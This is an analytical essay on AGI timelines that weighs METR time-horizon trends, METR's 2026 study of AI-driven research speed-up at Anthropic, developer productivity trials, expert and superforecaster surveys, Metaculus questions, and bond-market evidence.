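No ECI score corresponds to AGI, and a high score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

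### From long tasks to AGI

The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the forecast. METR's January update raised the number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate series based on machine-learning problems, also finds that a single curve fits the growth well. But language models estimated all of its human times, with no real timings to check them against.

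A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, so a model needs to improve much less to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed most of this easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was easier than it looks on the graph. This is a reason to distrust the 89-day trend, but it doesn't cast much doubt on growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes.

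Marcus objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all. METR's results for GPT-5 partly support him, since the model always solved some tasks and never solved others that took people about as long. But success still falls as tasks get longer, so human time has something to do with difficulty for AI.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He says METR timed a very small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. A computer can score every task, the AI doesn't have to deal with anyone else, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR itself lists most of these limits, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result.

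Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because METR found similar exponential growth in other fields. But METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose that AI has a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, in software but one 100 times shorter, about 1.7 hours, in its weakest important field. If both double every four months, the weaker field is 27 months behind. AI that could do month-long software tasks in mid-2027 would then not be able to do month-long tasks in every important field until the second half of 2029. The later date is the relevant one for AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly all intellectual work, but a company that wants to automate its own coding can use the earlier one.

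The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test that was closer to real research. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers look for ways to train a small language model faster. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500, or 16 hours of work, for each 1% they cut from the training time. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that volunteers had already optimised heavily. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR calculated that AI is the cheaper researcher only below a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. At METR's rates, $3,300 buys about 22 hours of a person's time, so even the best of these models was competitive only on small budgets. METR called its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and the test came before GPT-6 Astra.

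Some of the November tasks required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on coding and mathematics by rewarding it whenever an automatic check succeeds, but this is harder for a skill like choosing a research direction (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). AI is also improving at tasks that require judgement. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below. There are too few of these tasks to calculate a reliable trend for judgement, and forecasts of automated research depend on that trend.

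### If growth has to slow around 2030

All these extrapolations assume that companies can keep increasing the resources they put into AI. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argued in 2025 that they could do so until about 2030. By then the next big increase in training would require more money, electricity and chips than companies could easily get, and they would also struggle to keep expanding their research staff. Like Aschenbrenner, Todd concluded that if AGI did not come fairly soon, it could take much longer. He expected progress to slow unless AI became capable enough by about 2030 to generate the money for further growth or speed up its own development.

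As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose AGI needs up to ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with every amount in that range equally likely. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until the end of 2030, the chance of AGI is 10% in each year from 2027 to 2030, or 40% in total. If growth then falls to a quarter of that rate, the chance drops to 2.5% a year, and the median date is the end of 2034. Without the slowdown, the median would be the end of 2031.

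The argument is therefore a good reason to give each year before 2030 a higher chance of AGI than any year after it. It doesn't show that AGI before 2030 is likely, because the total chance depends on how much more effective compute AGI needs, which nobody knows. It also gives little reason to favour 2027 over 2029.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and developers reward its successes. Ord points out that this uses computing power inefficiently, because the model may work for a long time on a problem and learn only whether it succeeded. Companies could expand reinforcement learning without using much more computing power overall while it was a small part of training. A tenfold increase from 1% of the computing power used for training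 adds only 9% to the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up half, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

If Ord is right, the recent fast doubling is temporary. Suppose that from April 2026 the horizon doubles every four months until the end of the year, and every seven months after that. It would reach a working year in October 2029 instead of August 2028. The November measurements showed no slowdown, but they predate the period his forecast covers. More efficient algorithms or AI's own contribution to research could also offset slower growth in computing power.

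### Abilities that the tests may miss

Some researchers expect AGI later because they think present models lack something that more of the same training won't provide. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models lack continual learning, the ability to keep and build on what they learn while working, as an employee does. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, because predicting text doesn't teach a system enough about how the physical world works or how to plan in it.

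METR's tasks are a poor test of continual learning, because each one is self-contained and METR compares the AI with someone new to the project, such as a recent hire. A person gets faster over a year on a project, but a model that starts afresh each time does not. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If so, a 16-hour horizon covers only about 1.6 hours of that expert's work. At four months per doubling, AI would need another 13 months to reach 16 hours of the expert's work, and longer if experts kept improving.

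The usual reply is that a model can do much the same thing by keeping notes and reading them before each task, and that developers can add what it learned to the next model's training. Long tasks also require some learning along the way. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals problems that make sense only given earlier ones. The length of such tasks that models can complete has grown from minutes to many hours without any breakthrough in continual learning, so lacking it has held them back less than sceptics might have expected.

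Karpathy was surprised by how quickly coding agents improved. According to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, he tried the latest ones in December 2025, two months after giving his ten-year estimate, and wrote that AI was dramatically changing the programmer's profession. Agents can therefore become very useful without continual learning, but they may still need it in a job that takes months to learn. Notes may not be enough in such a job, because much of what an experienced researcher knows is hard to write down. One test would be to give an AI and a new employee the same series of related projects over several months and compare how much each improves.

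## What studies of AI at work on AI research show

Benchmarks can show that models are getting better at research tasks, but not how much a company's research speeds up when its staff use them. METR tried to measure that speedup inside Anthropic in 2026, and its results led several forecasters to move their dates earlier.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR relied only on records and interviews, and it neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, according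 to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Even so, the scores of those unreleased models gave METR evidence that outsiders didn't have. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. METR could place them on the same timeline as public models by using the day each became available to most Anthropic employees.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Those models also make a lasting change of pace more plausible. From public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate.

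### How much faster the models improved

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025, then checked how much the result depended on its methods.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
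| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only possible error in each model's score. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out a speed-up of only 10%.

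There are also reasons to be cautious about the figure of 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A company that starts behind can also speed up just by catching up. Suppose the best score in the industry rises by 14 points every year. If a trailing company gains 10 points one year and 19 the next, it has improved 1.9 times as fast as before, yet the industry's pace hasn't changed. Someone forecasting AGI needs to know the industry's pace too.

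METR listed reasons its overall estimate could be too high or too low. AECI relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen further, and AECI had sometimes understated how quickly AI's real-world effects were growing. METR also based its judgement partly on evidence that Anthropic didn't let it publish.

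### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

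In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports that two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This can fit with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can hire more people and run more experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. But the economists' finding is a reason to doubt that AI caused 80% of the extra speed. If AI caused 40%, its contribution would be a speed-up of 1.36 times (1 + 0.4 × 0.9) instead of 1.72.

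METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". The study is therefore evidence that AI is a strong research assistant, and the forecasts of automated research in 2027 assume that it will soon be able to do the whole job.

### Why METR discounted the 12-fold claim

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In October they said that the company's most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They answered by clicking emoji in informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity differs from a whole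 company's pace.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a smaller claim from earlier in the year, offers a way to interpret such numbers. If AI makes staff four times as productive, Anthropic should be equally happy to have no AI and employees who do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The writer thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

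Even a true 12-fold gain for each researcher wouldn't make the company's models improve 12 times as fast, because research also needs chips for experiments. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses a formula that he attributes to Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

Holding computing power fixed isolates the effect of AI assistance and makes the second term 1. A 12-fold researcher speed-up would then make research 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. METR's central estimate of AI's contribution, 1.72, would require researchers to work about 2.7 times as fast.

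Kwa had reached almost the same number in July by a different method. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. Under the simplest economic model, their total output is then multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. By the formula above, that makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

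Eight times as much code may not be eight times as useful. AI may write longer programs for the same job, and people ask it for things they would not have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, his estimate for a researcher falls to about 2 times. His central estimate was 2.5, which gives a research speed-up of about 1.7.

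That estimate is very close to METR's result, though it is based on the amount of code instead of benchmark scores. The agreement makes a twofold or threefold gain more plausible and a 12-fold gain less plausible. But both estimates rely on data from Anthropic, the exponent of 0.55 is uncertain, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on missing evidence.

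Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern if faster progress is dangerous. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, as he acknowledged, and leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

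On thezvi, Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so the missing pages might not settle the question.

METR also disclosed some limits on its independence. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

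The study found one clear case where a private document differed from a public one. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below 2x, Brinsa reports. In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2x, and the company said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

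The difference between "less than 2" and "about 2" matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to the policy, "in the coming weeks".

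### Whether anything will stop it

METR looked at whether a lack of new algorithmic ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments could stop further progress within 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant limit in any of these areas. It said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding had changed several times as more detailed information arrived.

This weakens one argument against AGI arriving in 2027, that Anthropic was about to run out of an input such as chips or data. It's much weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating, because a company can have enough chips and data to continue at its new pace and still find that each improvement takes more work than the last.

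### The randomised trials

METR's study of Anthropic had no control group, since nobody could observe the same company in 2026 without AI. METR had run a controlled experiment on a smaller question between February and June 2025, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task and compared how long the tasks took.

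Tasks took about 20% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. People can fail to notice how much time they spend writing instructions for an AI, waiting for it and correcting its mistakes. The trial is one reason METR is wary of Anthropic employees' self-reports.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. This time the results pointed to a speed-up. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust these numbers. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed many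 of the people AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably measure working time when developers ran several AI agents at once.

The first trial provides little evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, because it tested tools from early 2025 on people who already knew their code and so needed little help. The second trial suggests that AI had become more useful, but by then the people who relied on it most were the hardest to study.

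Surveys are easier to run, but their results are hard to interpret. In a survey published in May 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing work of only 1.4 to 2 times the value. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were slower with AI than without it. The two groups did different jobs, so both results could be right, but people may also remember early AI tools as more helpful than they were.

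METR (2026) had similar objections to a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, saying that the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much work AI does for them. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, and they said they could fully hand over up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mainly tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). A year later, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, according to its index. Benjamin Todd extrapolated the index's growth and projected near-complete automation by the end of 2027. But AI would probably take over the easiest work first, so the final few per cent could take much longer than the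 first 26%.

OpenAI and Google have published a different measure, how often AI succeeds at real internal tasks of various lengths. Naam finds from these data that AI is 80% reliable on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible instructions and for faults in the AI's tools.

Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives a time horizon of roughly six to nine hours, which is 33 times longer than the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real tasks doubled every four months, it would reach the benchmark's present level in about 20 months.

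Experts can be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which may explain part of this gap. Correcting for a tenfold difference would shrink the gap at OpenAI to about 3.3 times, or seven months of progress, which would be a much smaller problem for a forecast of AGI in 2027 or 2028.

Naam's finding that OpenAI's horizon grew slowly between June and October is more damaging, because the delay will keep getting longer if the slow growth continues. But four or five months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed during it. Researchers who trust an AI more will give it harder jobs, which can hold down its success rate even while it improves.

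Experiments on complete research projects also found that AI was better at the technical work than at the rest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that an AI can build and run experiments before it can be trusted to decide which ones would answer the question.

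### How both findings can be true

An AI that often fails can still save its users a lot of time. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, the AI succeeds with probability p, and it takes c minutes to write the instructions and check the result. If the person does the task by hand whenever the AI fails, then on average

time with AI = c + (1 − p) × T

Suppose an AI succeeds half the time on a four-hour task, and a person does the task when it fails. If instructing and checking the AI takes 20 minutes, the average time falls from 240 minutes to 140, and the person works 1.7 times as fast. The AI's 80% horizon could still be only a few minutes. If instructing and checking takes 150 minutes, the average rises to 270 minutes and the AI slows the person down, as it did in METR's first trial.

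Naam's figures and METR's don't contradict each other, because Naam asks how long a task AI can finish reliably, and METR asked how fast Anthropic's models were improving while people directed the work. OpenAI's experience fits this explanation. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed had needed human intervention. A researcher who intervenes only briefly in such a task still saves most of the time it would have taken.

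Benchmark scores may also be rising faster than AI's usefulness. In Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR warns that the speed-up may be confined to well-specified tasks that a computer or language model can grade, rather than "messy" ones. AI research includes both. It is easy to check whether a training program runs faster, but it can take months to learn whether a new research direction was worth pursuing.

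This distinction matters a great deal for the forecasts because AI that handles only the well-specified part can double a company's pace but can't replace its researchers. If they still have to do a tenth of the work themselves, at their old speed and one step after another, research can go at most ten times as fast, however good the AI is at the rest. Monthly figures from Anthropic on its real tasks, like those OpenAI publishes, would show whether the human share is shrinking.

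### Slow adoption and fast laboratories

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, even if the technology improves quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised work around them, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses, hospitals and courts to need similar changes, and to change especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

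This is a strong argument against expecting most office jobs to disappear soon after AGI arrives, but it applies much less to research inside an AI company. Anthropic doesn't have to persuade a customer or wait for a regulator before its own staff use a new model. Its staff were already using unreleased models and know better than anyone how to work with them. If those models speed up the next round of research, progress can accelerate while most businesses are still deciding what to buy.

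But slow adoption could also limit what a laboratory can build. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers of self-driving cars needed experience on real roads, and that safety concerns kept them from gathering it quickly. An AI company can test a coding model on its own code every day, but it has no comparable way to gain experience running a hospital or a law firm. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to expect a delay between automated AI research and AI that can do all white-collar work than to expect automated research to come late.

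## What surveys, forecasting platforms and markets say

Most AI researchers who answer surveys expect AGI decades later than Kokotajlo does. The large surveys all predate METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, so the respondents had not seen that evidence.

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish on machine learning. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report. A second series of surveys covers AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Its spring 2026 results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The website Cybernews polled a much smaller group in October, according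 to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers in all, for both AI Impacts questions | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | As above | Machines could take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
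| Forecasting Research Institute, 20 April to 11 May 2026 | AI experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, same dates | Superforecasters | As above | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Cybernews, 1 to 9 October 2026 | 103 researchers | AI can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 22% say it already exists; another 24% expect it within two years |

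The institute's median forecast of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Including the 20% chance that it won't lowers the probabilities to roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two separate questions.

The institute's definition is also demanding. AGI must be for sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that did all of Anthropic's research but was used only inside the company wouldn't count. So someone could expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still give the panel a later date for AGI. But the definition can't explain most of the gap between the panel and Kokotajlo, who thinks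 AI will probably be more competent than any human expert before 2029.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less, but the sample is still useful for following opinion over time. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024, so the wait until that date fell from 45 years to 18.

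*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes an older pattern in which forecasters consistently put AGI 15 to 25 years away. AI Impacts' respondents differed in that the wait they predicted kept shrinking. But people who expect to move their date earlier next year should move it now, and researchers as a group have had to move theirs earlier several times.

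The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, surveyed 475 people in 2025, and about three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They weren't giving a date, and a researcher who thinks AGI needs a new idea may still expect someone to have that idea soon. In the Cybernews poll, 52% said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, although almost half said it already existed or would within two years. Only 19% said current methods were enough. More people than that said AGI already existed, so a few people's answers are hard to reconcile.

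### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts asks some participants about "every task" and others about "every occupation". The two forecast dates should be close together, since an occupation is just a collection of tasks, but they were 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and still 56 years apart in the latest one. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why. Perhaps people think of tests when they read "every task" and of nurses and judges when they read "every occupation".

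Whatever the reason, a gap this large shows that many researchers don't have a settled date in mind, so the difference between AI Impacts' 2042 and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 means little. Wording also affects the early forecasts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027, but automation of every occupation didn't reach 10% until 2037. So even in 2023, a large group of researchers, when asked about tasks, gave a very demanding form of AGI a real chance of arriving by 2027.

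Wording also caused a dispute over the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on its panel, in 2025. The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for events. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

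titotal, the blogger who had criticised the *AI 2027* model, was among those who explained the mistake. Suppose one forecaster is certain that opinion will divide and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but the first thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The scenario that matches best also needn't have come true, since progress could fall well short of the rapid description and still be closer to it than to the others. The institute corrected both its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected 23% is a forecast of what the panel will say, and there is no way to convert it into a probability of rapid progress.

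The spring 2026 question on AGI avoids the first problem. It is also about the panel's future opinion, but it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

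### Expert panels have been too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached gold standard in July 2025, so their Brier scores are about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better. The specialists did about as well as Christiano, and the superforecasters did worse.

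The panel made a similar mistake in spring 2026. The best AI then had an 80% time horizon of about 1.5 hours on METR's tasks, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

The experts' forecast for a longer horizon was stranger, with a median date of 2030 for 8 hours. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 meant doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend, but going from 1.5 to 8 hours by the middle of 2030 meant doubling only about every 21 months. The median expert therefore expected growth to continue for the rest of 2026 and then slow sharply. Superforecasters said 2028, which requires a much smaller slowdown, and the public said 2037.

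The institute had already said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

These errors are a good reason to distrust 2050 as a median, but they don't show how much earlier it should be. The institute's AGI question is about work, and benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's usefulness for real work. Experts could therefore underestimate every benchmark and still be roughly right about when AI will outperform good professionals in every office job. Panel members who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their expected score for AI's impact by 2040 only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture.

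80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them have shortened their estimates of the time until AGI in recent years. It concludes that no group is especially reliable and that their forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

### Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus lets anyone give a probability or a range of dates and combines the answers into a community forecast. Its two long-running questions about AGI both require a single system to pass every test.

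| Question | What the AI must do | Median on 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | Pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics part of a US college admission test and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | Pass a harder Turing test with expert questioners, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and coding | October 2032 |

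About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. According to 80,000 Hours, the average Metaculus estimate for AGI fell from 50 years away to five within about four years, reaching around 2030 in early 2025. By July 2026 the median was October 2032, so the community's date hadn't moved earlier despite the rapid progress of coding agents.

These dates are hard to compare with Kokotajlo's. An AI could automate all of Anthropic's research without being able to build a model car, so people who expect robotics to lag behind should predict a later date for the second question than for a Superhuman AI Researcher. A system could also meet the first question's requirements and be useless as a researcher. Someone also has to run the tests, and a company with a very capable model may see no reason to teach it *Montezuma's Revenge*.

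### What interest rates should show

Investors have money at stake, so some economists have looked to interest rates for evidence of their expectations about AGI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or to be dead by then, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

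The standard Ramsey formula expresses this as

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ is how much people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years.

If ρ is 1%, g is 2% and σ is 1, the interest rate is 3%. If AGI raised growth to 10%, the rate would be 11%. If investors were certain that this jump would happen in two years, a ten-year bond would cover two years at 3% and eight at 11%, so it should yield an average of 9.4%. If they saw a 20% chance of the jump and otherwise expected ordinary growth, the yield should be about 4%, and with a 50% chance it should be nearly 6%.

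A higher chance of catastrophe raises interest rates by raising ρ. In September, Christiano gave a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years, or about 5% a year. If investors agreed and expected such a catastrophe to make their savings worthless, a three-year bond should yield about 8% instead of 3%.

Actual rates have been much lower. Long-term US government bonds yielded about 4.25% on average in 2023 and 2024, or a little over 2% after allowing for 2% inflation. In an earlier version of their argument, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

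Real rates are already below the 3% that the formula predicts for a world without AGI, so the extra percentage point that a 20% chance of AGI should add could easily go unnoticed among the formula's other errors. A widespread belief in AGI by 2028 should be much easier to see. The test therefore suggests that most of the money in bond markets belongs to people who don't share Kokotajlo's view, provided the formula describes how they would behave if they did.

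### What happened when companies released models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for changes in US bond yields around the dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models. Their July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, and it found that long-term yields fell around releases. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. According to the Ramsey formula, news of faster AI progress should have raised yields.

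To see whether this was chance, they picked 5,000 random sets of dates from the same years and measured the changes around those. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds they tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance with much confidence.

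They also used Metaculus to sort the releases. Its median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of them and later around 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around those 17. This is some evidence that investors were reacting to news about AI progress, but in the opposite direction to the one the simple theory predicts.

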